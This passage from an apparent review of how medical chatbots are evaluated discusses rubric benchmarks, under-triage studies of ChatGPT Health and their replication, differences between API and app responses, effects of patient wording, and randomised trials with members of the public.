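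Guidelines and physicians' opinions also vary by country. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test, notes that HealthBench does not cover guidelines specific to China. ClinConsensus has 2,500 cases, each with 30 criteria that follow Chinese practice, and two grading models apply these criteria.

### Tests for women's and maternal health

The simplest rubric has one item, a known error that the reply should avoid. Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) used this method in *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models*. Seventeen experts, including physicians and pharmacists, wrote 345 questions, and a randomly chosen model answered each one. The researchers kept 96 questions that a model had got wrong, including 41 on obstetrics and gynaecology, and put them to 13 models. A human evaluator with a doctorate in clinical sciences checked whether each new answer contained the original error.

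The models failed on about 60% of the questions. GPT-5 had the lowest failure rate, at 47%, and the small model Ministral-8B had the highest, at 73%. The researchers kept only questions that a model had already failed, so these rates are much higher than the rate for the questions as first written, which was 28% by the paper's count. The experts had rejected 143 answers to those questions, but a later review removed 47 of them, some because the question was a duplicate or the error was too minor. Counting all 143, the rate may have been as high as 41%.

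The failure rates could also be too low, because an answer with a new error passed as long as it avoided the old one. The test is therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they are wrong. Even the comparisons are rough, since GPT-5 failed 47% of the 51 questions from a patient's point of view, with a 95% confidence interval from 34% to 61%.

Ren (2026), in *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, assembled a far larger collection for maternal, newborn, child and reproductive health. *mamabench* contains 25,949 items from seven existing sources, but 23,241 are multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical exams. Only 2,339 use rubrics, and all of these come from HealthBench. Some of them must repeat the same conversations, because Ren took them from three overlapping versions of HealthBench. The versions' sizes add up to more than 9,600 conversations, but HealthBench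 has only 5,000. The number of distinct conversations in *mamabench* may be close to 1,209, the number taken from the main version.

Ren picked out 6,853 physician-graded examples in the field from OpenAI's data, including 2,284 on maternal health. Ren does not supply a grading model adjusted for maternal health, but researchers can run any grading model on these examples to see how often it matches the physicians before trusting its scores. This check is useful because a grader that performs well across medicine may do worse on pregnancy. However, the examples use the same conversations as one part of the test, so a grader tuned on them would have an advantage on that part.

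### One assistant, four kinds of test

*MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes four methods used to test a maternal health assistant for women in India. The assistant works on WhatsApp in English, Hindi and Assamese. It sends a prepared message when someone seems to need urgent care, and otherwise writes an answer based on passages from guidelines.

For the safety test, experts described 150 patients and labelled each as needing emergency care, same-day care or neither. The researchers wrote a query for each patient in all three languages. The assistant recommended care for 239 of the 270 queries that needed it (88.5%) and for 24 of the 180 that did not. It recommended care for 97% of the emergencies but only 80% of the same-day cases, the group to which the headache at 32 weeks would probably belong. The 97% includes 14 emergencies for which the assistant advised only same-day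 care, which is under-triage.

Next, Google's Gemini Pro graded answers to 781 real questions. An early version of this grader agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. It marked advice from Indian guidelines as incorrect, penalised the assistant for admitting that it didn't know, and rewarded fluent but unsupported claims. The researchers improved agreement by giving Gemini the guideline passages and telling it to judge whether they supported the answer, instead of relying on its own knowledge.

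That change fixed a fault, but the score now measures something closer to grounding in the source text than to accuracy. An answer that faithfully repeats an outdated passage can therefore pass.

Three maternal health experts then reviewed 59 of the answers. For correctness, Gemini's weighted kappa with the experts was 0.31, and the experts' kappa with one another was 0.45. For quality of communication, the figures were 0.05 and 0.14, so neither Gemini nor the experts measured it reliably. Most disagreements were small, averaging less than half a point on a three-point scale.

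Finally, the researchers ran a randomised pilot with about 30,000 users. Over 14 days, those with the new assistant sent an average of 1.14 messages each, compared with 0.73 for those with the older scripted system. About one in five people in each group sent at least one message. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that more messages are not evidence of better knowledge or health. People may write more because an answer helped them or because it confused them.

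The pilot also used a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write the answers on WhatsApp. GPT-4 Turbo had written the answers in the earlier tests, so those results don't establish how accurate the pilot's answers were.

### Large rubrics and small panels

The clearest advantage of using a rubric with a grading model is that researchers can test many more answers. Finding no harmful answers among 5,000 would put the true rate below about one in 1,700, compared with one in seven for 20 answers, although the grading model's errors make the estimate somewhat less precise than it appears. Researchers can also give new models the same questions and criteria as old ones, which panels rarely do. For each of the 525 cases in HealthBench Professional, *InclusionMed* collected eight replies from every model, or 4,200 per model, which a panel of five clinicians could hardly read.

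Rubrics are also more specific than most panels' scales, so researchers can see exactly which points a reply missed.

A drawback of fixed rubrics is that any mistake in them carries over into the scores. A clinician who reads an answer in late 2026 can apply current guidance, while HealthBench's criteria date from May 2025 or earlier. If a guideline changes, a model that follows the new advice loses points, so scores can fall as answers improve. The grading model is unlikely to flag these errors, because its task is only to apply the criteria.

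Rubrics can also miss errors that their writers did not anticipate. If the headache rubric had no item on ibuprofen, a reply that recommended it could score 100%. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this problem in their test of 282 questions about pancreatic cancer. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score (82.3%) but made factual errors more often than OpenAI's other models. In one answer, the small model Llama-3.1-8B described a chemotherapy drug as a targeted therapy, an error that rubric writers would be unlikely to anticipate.

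Zhao and colleagues therefore checked every factual statement separately, using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. They counted an error only when both models found one. 6.0% of the answers from GPT-4o and from Gemini 2.5 Pro contained an error, compared with 53.8% from Llama-3.1-8B. Gemini's figure may understate its errors, because Gemini helped check its own answers.

When Zhao and colleagues used rubrics written by GPT-5 instead of doctors, scores rose by an average of 17.9 points, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. Model-written rubrics would be cheaper to extend and update, and they may be good enough for choosing between models, but they would make every model look better than the doctors' rubrics do.

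## Experiments that change the test and keep the question the same

Clinicians and grading models can score only the answers a chatbot gave under the conditions of the test. Researchers decide how to word the question, whether the chatbot may reply in its own words, and whether to use the consumer app or the API. To measure the effect of one of these decisions, they can change it, keep the medical content fixed, and compare the scores.

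A researcher might ask the question about a headache at 32 weeks of pregnancy 20 times for a reply in the chatbot's own words and 20 times for a choice between four levels of urgency. If the chatbot advises a same-day check 19 times in the first format and 11 times in the second, the patient's condition can't explain the difference, since it was the same throughout. The researcher needs to repeat the question because replies can differ even when nothing has changed, as GPT-4o's paired pregnancy answers did.

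### Where the figure of 52% comes from

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, the health section of ChatGPT, on triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. They used it from 9 to 11 January 2026, days after OpenAI launched it.

The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios. One version included test results and examination findings, and the other gave only symptoms and history. They then made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes, or short written cases, by changing the patient's race and gender, and by including or leaving out a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms and an obstacle to getting care. ChatGPT Health answered each variant once, giving 960 answers in total.

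The prompt required ChatGPT Health to give a short explanation, a confidence percentage and one letter: A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department now). It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first.

Three physicians set the correct level for each vignette. By their standard, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 answers (51.6%). All 64 answers came from the four vignettes for which D was the single correct level. These covered only two illnesses, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin causes a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

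| Emergency | Under-triaged, with test results | Under-triaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| DKA | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The researchers added the last row on 27 January, after a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies. If all six illnesses count, the under-triage rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. Both 17% and 52% depend on which illnesses the researchers chose, so neither is the rate for emergencies in general.

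The 16 variants add less information than they seem to. The 64 answers are repeated answers about two illnesses, so the true uncertainty is much larger than the 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 63%, which assumes independent answers. In comments published with Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, the same reviewer similarly noted that the variations had little effect on the answers, so ChatGPT Health had not really faced 960 separate tests.

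The 52% also leaves out urgent conditions whose level was less clear-cut. For 12 scenarios, including appendicitis and a blood clot in the leg, the physicians accepted either C or D, and 99.5% of ChatGPT Health's answers were one of the two.

### Choosing a letter or replying in free text

People who use a chatbot at home don't ask it to choose from lettered answers. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of how much the format had affected the result. The researchers tested the models through the API because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work.

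The first study used 17 new cases written with the help of language models. For an asthma attack that needed emergency care, each model received the same description 50 times. Half the runs asked the model to answer with a letter, and the other half asked for a free-text reply.

| Model | Advised emergency care, letter | Advised emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
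| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

All five models advised emergency care every time they answered in free text. When they could answer only with a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care and Claude always did, so a letter-only test would have wrongly suggested that Gemini never recognises this emergency.

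However, the result doesn't hold even for another asthma case. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original study's symptom-only asthma vignette and its exact prompt, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care for all 16 variants and Claude Opus 4.6 for only seven. The format can therefore hide good advice, but one vignette can't show how often this happens or which models it affects.

In the second study, the researchers gave six models the original 60 vignettes in four formats. They used either the original wording or a patient-style rewrite containing the same facts, and asked the models to answer with either a letter or free text. A physician checked the rewrites without seeing any answers, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency.

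| Wording and answer format | Acceptable level, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter (the exact prompt) | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

In the second study, patient-style messages with free-text replies scored 3.1 points below the exact prompt, whereas in the first, natural messages scored 6.4 points above exam-style ones. The first study changed several things at once, including the instructions given to the model and, in some versions, the amount of medical detail. The second is the better test because it held the facts fixed.

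The effect of the answer format also depended on the wording. Switching from a letter to free text lowered accuracy by about one point with the original wording but by 5.7 points with the patient wording. If the researchers had changed the format only on the original vignettes, they would have concluded that format hardly affects overall accuracy.

The answer format also changed the models' ranking. With patient wording, Gemini 3 Flash tied for first place in free text (81.7%) but came last in multiple choice (80.0%). Its score barely changed, while the OpenAI and Claude models scored 4 to 13 points higher in multiple choice than in free text. Each score comes from only 120 answers, so the exact order is uncertain, but a multiple-choice ranking may not apply to the free-text advice people read.

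### When "today" counts as a mistake

Free-text replies have to be converted to letters before they can be compared with letter answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to do this, and told them to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed.

In the symptom-only DKA vignette, for example, a typical reply said that the symptoms looked like DKA and told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no level for "today" between "now" (D) and "within 24–48 hours" (C), so the grading models often classed this advice as C, one level too low. Every free-text reply that counted as under-triage on the four emergencies was a C.

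Deciding between C and D depended partly on interpretation. When six models answered this vignette in free text with its original wording, one grading model gave D to one of the six replies and the other gave D to five. Across all four emergencies in that format, the same answers had an under-triage rate of 46% by one grading model's grades and 25% by the other's.

The headache at 32 weeks would cause the same problem. If the reference standard is D, a chatbot that tells the person to contact the maternity unit today is marked wrong. If it is C, a chatbot that tells them to see a doctor within two days is marked correct, although pre-eclampsia can become dangerous sooner. A scale with a same-day level, like the one used to test the Indian maternal health assistant, avoids both mistakes.

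The 50% may reflect more than a scoring error. Fraile Navarro and colleagues sometimes describe the advice as identical in both formats, but they acknowledge that each format produced a separate reply. A model that chooses "go to the ER now" may be giving more urgent advice than one that writes "be seen today". Users read the written replies, and someone with DKA might take "today" to mean after work.

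A reply that depends on a glucose reading can still be good advice if the person can take the reading and report back. About 60% of the free-text replies made the next step depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question, but the test ended before anyone could answer. A physician who co-wrote the paper judged 20 of 23 sampled replies to be safe, but the sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included difficult cases.

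### What remains of the safety concern

Ramaswamy's group does not seem to have replied publicly to the replication, but it had answered the same objection during peer review, when reviewers criticised the forced letter and the unrealistic prompts. The researchers said they had chosen the letter deliberately because it made scoring reproducible and less subjective. They acknowledged that it could suppress hedged advice and that they had not tested other prompts. OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, the GP magazine Pulse reported.

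In their reply to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that real patients write less clearly than the vignettes, so the true error rate was probably at least as high as the one they found. The replication only partly supports this. Patient-style wording increased under-triage of the four emergencies when the models answered in free text, but it improved overall accuracy when they had to choose a letter. The patient-style messages also contained every fact in the original vignettes, so neither study shows what happens when patients leave facts out.

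The replication also can't show that ChatGPT Health was safe in January. According to the original study's log, the product ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, while Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models without the app's settings. The available comparison suggests similar performance, though. On the 60 basic vignettes, before any changes to race, gender or circumstances, ChatGPT Health chose an acceptable triage level for 80.0%, compared with 81.8% for the six models. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies.

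The replication partly supports the asthma result. Models often under-triaged the symptom-only vignette in all four formats, but the physician who audited the replication did not agree that D was the only defensible triage level for a patient who could still speak in full sentences.

ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line below its answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios that mentioned suicidal thoughts and found that the banner appeared with only 41 of 224 answers. In one scenario, it appeared every time the message contained only symptoms and history, but never when the researchers added normal test results. These results do not depend on how anyone scores a letter. The replication could not test the banner because it used the API instead of the app.

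Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the group's press release, describes the banner as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The banner appeared with 16 of 96 answers when the person had active suicidal thoughts and had considered a method, and with 23 of 96 when they had not. Each count comes from a single scenario, so the evidence that the banner was inverted is much weaker than the evidence that it was inconsistent.

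Other tests have also found missed emergencies, but at lower rates. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) collected most of the answers for *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* in March 2026. The chatbots also had to choose a letter, and they under-triaged 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%). In 97% of all errors, the chatbots advised more urgent care than the case needed.

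*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in high-risk answers to questions about breathing problems: 4 of 50 from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. These results justify continued concern about under-triage, but they don't justify telling the public that chatbots miss half of all emergencies.

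### The same model through the API and the app

The replication used the API, as many large evaluations do, while patients use the app. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Challenges of Auditing*. They took 50 questions patients had posted on a medical consultation website and submitted each one three times through every access mode, always in a new conversation with no personal data or chat history.

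The researchers tested GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking through the API and ChatGPT from 1 to 22 April 2026, then GPT-5.3 in ChatGPT Health on 4 and 5 August. ChatGPT Health switched on for 42 of the 50 questions. The other eight were about someone else's health, so a parent asking about a baby might not get the health version.

| Average per answer | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT Health | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
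|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Words | 268 | 377 | 373 | 425 | 451 |
| List items per 100 words | 4.1 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Answers asking for more information | 54% | 76% | 91% | 77% | 52% |

GPT-5.3's answers were easier to read in the ChatGPT app than through the API, but GPT-5.4's were harder. Researchers therefore can't correct API results by subtracting a grade, because that would improve the estimate for GPT-5.3 but worsen it for GPT-5.4. With a target of grade 8, GPT-5.3 would fail on its API average and just pass on its app average.

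Some of the gap may come from how readability software counts lists, because for both models, the access mode that produced more list items had the lower reading grade.

Access mode also affected how often the model asked for more information. A rubric that gives points for asking how many weeks pregnant someone is could underrate GPT-5.3 if the researchers used the API, and overrate GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4 had web search switched on, and Pu and colleagues compared the pages it cited in different answers to the same question. They measured overlap as the number of pages cited in both answers divided by the number cited in either. If two answers cite five pages each and share one, the overlap is 1/9, or 11%.

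| GPT-5.4 answers compared | Overlap of cited pages | Overlap of cited websites |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs through the same access mode | 17–18% | 39% |
| One run through the API, one through ChatGPT | 10.9% | 29.8% |

Most of the variation appeared between runs of the same question through the same access mode. The answers cited between four and five pages on average, and two such runs typically had only one or two pages in common. If someone checks the sources in one answer, the next person to ask the question will therefore probably see a different list. Checking one answer to each of many questions can still give a fair estimate of how good a chatbot's sources are on average.

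The clinical content was more stable. The researchers listed the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer added to those in the question. For GPT-5.3, these lists overlapped by 65% between two runs through the same access mode and by 62% between the API and ChatGPT. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 62% and 59%. The levels of care mentioned, such as self-care or the emergency department, did not differ significantly between access modes.

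Even so, 65% is low enough to matter. If two answers each mention six such items, they share about five, and each includes about one that the other leaves out. The missing item could be a serious diagnosis. Pu and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, so their study doesn't show whether the app or the API gives safer advice.

### Changing how the patient writes

Patients' messages can be emotional, vague or misspelt, and may include remarks irrelevant to the diagnosis. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite patient cases in a more colourful or more uncertain tone, or with the patient's gender switched or removed. Five models and a group of physicians then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

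On the original cases, GPT-4o was correct 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%, judged against the majority view of three physicians. When the cases used a colourful tone, accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model.

A rewrite can accidentally make a patient sound sicker, so a new recommendation may be right. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. Averaged over all four kinds of rewrite, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8. This is good evidence that those two models reacted to wording that did not change physicians' judgement. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may react less to such wording.

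There is some evidence of the same problem in Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave it the symptom-only DKA vignette with the original prompt. It chose emergency care for all eight variants without a remark playing down the symptoms, but for only one of the eight with such a remark. In the original study of ChatGPT Health, these remarks had no significant effect on cases with one correct level. Where two levels were acceptable, the share of answers that moved to a different level rose from 3.3% without the remarks to 13.3% with them.

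Patients' questions can also contain false assumptions. A patient who asks "How much ibuprofen can I take for a headache at 32 weeks?" assumes that ibuprofen is suitable. A chatbot might reply with a dose, even if it would correctly answer "Can I take ibuprofen?" *MedRedFlag* (2026) collects 1,103 real patient questions containing 1,875 false assumptions, identified from physicians' replies correcting them. The collection shows that such questions are easy to find, but not how common they are, because it includes only questions with a false assumption.

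High average scores can hide a failure to correct false assumptions in a question. In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo's answers to real questions about cancer scored 4.13 on average, compared with 3.20 for social workers' answers. Yet the physicians noticed that models often answered questions without correcting the false beliefs in them. For pregnancy, Vissamsetty and colleagues included common Indian myths among their 17 questions, but they did not compare each myth with a neutral version of the same question, so a wrong answer could be due to the false assumption or to a gap in the model's knowledge.

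### Asking in another language

The correct advice can change with the language of the question, as in de Vries and colleagues' example of a Dutch woman whose waters break. *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (2025) describes translating English and German health questions into Turkish and Chinese, then dividing the answers into parts to see where they disagreed, though two answers that disagree may both be right for their own countries.

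*Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Generating Telugu Responses* (Bhanusree, Vissamsetty and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini and Perplexity on pregnancy questions in several languages, including Telugu, which is spoken in southern India. Gynaecologists rated Gemini best for accurate and coherent answers in Telugu, while Perplexity did well when the question itself was in Telugu. A chatbot's ranking in English may therefore be a poor guide for someone who writes in another language.

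A test that uses translations of well-formed English questions is still easier than real use. Jha and colleagues report that women using the Indian maternal health service often sent short messages that mixed languages and left out symptoms or the stage of pregnancy. A fair test would include messages like these, and its reference standard would give a chatbot credit for asking about the missing details.

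### What to vary before applying a figure to users

Free-text replies in the consumer app are the natural starting point for a study about the public, because that is what people receive. If researchers use the API because it is faster, they can also put a sample of the questions through the app and report the difference. They should repeat this for each new model, since the difference reversed between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Pu and colleagues want regulators to make companies give researchers access to the same set-up that consumers use.

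Each question needs at least two wordings, one tidy and one closer to how patients write, and a clinician needs to check that the medical facts are the same. Testing wording and answer format together is worthwhile because, in the second replication study, free-text answers clearly lowered accuracy only when the messages used patient wording.

Testing the headache question with two wordings, two access modes and five runs of each combination would produce 20 answers. Doing the same for 50 questions would produce 1,000 answers, too many for most panels to grade but manageable for a grading model if clinicians have checked a sample of its grades. The uncertainty in the results should reflect a sample of 50 questions, not 1,000 answers.

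Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend reporting how often graders disagree and whether incorrect advice is too urgent or not urgent enough. They also suggest writing the patient's replies in advance. For example, if the chatbot asks about blurred vision, the researcher sends the prepared answer, and the graders score the advice that follows.

A single figure is a reasonable summary if the result is similar across these versions. If the result varies widely, as in the replication, where under-triage ranged from 17% to 50%, the researchers should report the range and say which version is closest to how people use chatbots.

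## Studies in which members of the public use or judge the answers

The tests described so far score what a chatbot writes, so they can't show what a person does after reading it. Suppose a reply to the headache question recommends paracetamol in the first line and mentions pre-eclampsia in the fifth paragraph. A clinician could give it full marks for completeness, but a woman who stops after the first line will miss the warning. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to give members of the public a chatbot and record what these people understand or decide.

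### A randomised trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind to include a group without a chatbot. Between 21 August and 14 October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK played the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named every medical condition they thought relevant.

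Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Naming any one of these conditions counted as correct.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. Controls could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

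| Outcome | Models given the full scenario | Participants using a model | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | Under half, but significantly better than model users |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | No significant difference from model users |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for controls as for chatbot users, and the table's "under half" is based on this figure. Across all four groups, 43.0% of responses gave the right course of action, and people tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had. With 600 responses per group, the trial could have missed a true difference of five or six percentage points for any one model. It is therefore good evidence that these chatbots didn't greatly improve people's choices, but it can't rule out a small benefit or harm.

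Bean and colleagues say on their project website that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement than with a chatbot. The trial supports this for naming a condition but not for deciding what to do, which usually matters more to the patient.

Participants who had used GPT-4o made no better choices than controls, but they were more likely to say they would recommend such models to family and friends for medical purposes. A survey of user satisfaction alone would not have shown this lack of improvement.

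### Where the right answer was lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much was lost before the participants gave their final answers.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

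On average, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points when the models had to rely on what participants told them, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Getting people to describe their symptoms fully would therefore have prevented less than half of the total drop.

The mixture of right and wrong suggestions probably caused part of the second loss. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, hardly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

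The researchers then read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information. Someone with gallstones, for example, didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In another, the chatbot wrote at length about pre-eclampsia, which was not central to the scenario, because the participant had used the word. In one reply, a chatbot recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to a person in the UK.

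The most serious example involved two people who described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain, so the different advice had some medical basis, although Bean and colleagues present it as inconsistency. The first reply was still dangerous because those three symptoms can also mean meningitis. Asking when the headache started would have been better.

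Researchers may also disagree about how to judge a conversation. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters judged some of the trial's longest conversations using a form for assessing doctors' communication. When a chatbot failed to respond, one rater considered it a technical fault and the other called it "hostile".

Coverage of the trial often confused what the chatbots wrote with what participants took from it. Salisbury (2026) wrote in the BMJ article *AI medical chatbots—more hype than help* that chatbots talking to real people "arrive at the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases". That figure is close to the share of participants who wrote down a relevant condition, but the chatbots had mentioned one about twice as often.

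### Can a model play the patient?

Trials with people are slow, so researchers sometimes have a second model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tested this in 300 conversations. They gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult the same three models.

The simulated patients did better than the human participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

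The simulations also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than on another, human participants did only two or three points better at choosing what to do. At naming conditions, the simulated patients' scores were unrelated to the human participants' scores.

Scores on multiple-choice exam questions were also a poor guide to how well people did when using a model. The researchers selected 236 questions on the same medical conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on them while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer.

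### Old models and pretend patients

The most common objection to the trial is that its models are out of date. GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024, but GPT-5 thinking scored more than twice as high on HealthBench a year later. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably do better on medical tests, but say nobody knows whether this would help users, because the models in their trial already did well when given the full scenario.

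That answer is stronger for naming conditions than for choosing what to do. On their own, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, so better models could plausibly give users better advice. Newer chatbots also often ask for more information, as GPT-5.3 did in ChatGPT Health. This might reduce errors caused by incomplete messages, but it would not necessarily help people choose between right and wrong suggestions.

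Another limitation is that the participants weren't ill. The researchers used written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they acknowledge that scenarios leave out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. They recommend more realistic tests once chatbots succeed with scenarios.

Participants playing a role may have done better or worse than real patients would. A person with a real headache knows whether it came on suddenly and has a stronger reason to read the whole reply than a participant paid £2.25. But the participants had a written description of all the important symptoms, while real patients have to work out for themselves what to mention.

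### Newer models and people with real symptoms

Nobody seems to have repeated this trial with models from 2025 or 2026, so it isn't known whether the gap between models and their users has narrowed. A repeat would need a different control group, because controls who used a search engine would now be reading a language model's answer too. AI summaries were still uncommon in search results in autumn 2024, but by September 2026 Google showed one for almost every health question that Agnoli and colleagues submitted.

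The closest evidence comes from three Google studies of people with their own health concerns. The largest, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), analysed conversations with 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States between June 2025 and April 2026. The study randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four were instructed to ask follow-up questions to gather more information.

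For 517 users who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, doctors checked whether it matched any of the chatbot's top five suggestions. The diagnosis matched for 77.5% of users with the two versions based on standard medical questions, and for 72.1% with the two versions that chose their own questions. The version led by the user was significantly less accurate. This is good evidence that a chatbot should ask questions before suggesting a cause, although some users already had their diagnosis and may have described their symptoms to fit it.

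Breda and colleagues compare their results with the 34.5% from the UK trial, which they treat as the models' accuracy. The fairer comparison is with the 66% to 73% of conversations in which those models mentioned a relevant condition, and by that measure the improvement is small. Even this is rough, because the illnesses and the scoring differed. The Fitbit study also didn't record which suggestion users believed or what they decided to do, so it can't show whether users have become more likely to accept a correct suggestion.

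In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people each discussed a health question of their own with two chatbots, ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version trained to ask for context. They rated the version that asked for context more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them, but it also showed its current best answer in a separate column, so the layout may explain part of the preference. The study measured satisfaction, which in the UK trial did not reliably indicate whether people had made better decisions.

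The third study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), covered people preparing for a doctor's appointment. Between November 2025 and May 2026, it compared Gemini 2.5 Flash given minimal instructions with the same model told to guide users through the preparation step by step. After the conversation, 73.8% of users of the guided version felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of users of the other version. Clinicians also rated the guided conversations as comprehensive more often (67.2% against 50.6%).

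Both groups used a chatbot, so the study shows the benefit of a guided conversation but not whether using a chatbot is better than not using one. Of the people who answered a survey two weeks later, only 59 had seen a clinician. Among those 59, 71.7% of the guided group and 69.2% of the other group had raised the topics they had prepared, a difference far too small to detect with so few people.

### When patients and physicians rate the same answers

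Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between users' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, and concluded that the two measure separate things. They may well be right, but their test looked only for correlations stronger than 0.30. Clinicians also rated more than 90% of the conversations safe at every step, which left few unsafe ones for users to rate differently.

In a smaller study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) took 30 posts from a Reddit medical forum and collected one answer to each from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one.

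| Average rating | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physicians** | | | |
| Medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| **Lay people** | | | |
| Gives clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Easy to understand | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Trustworthy | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

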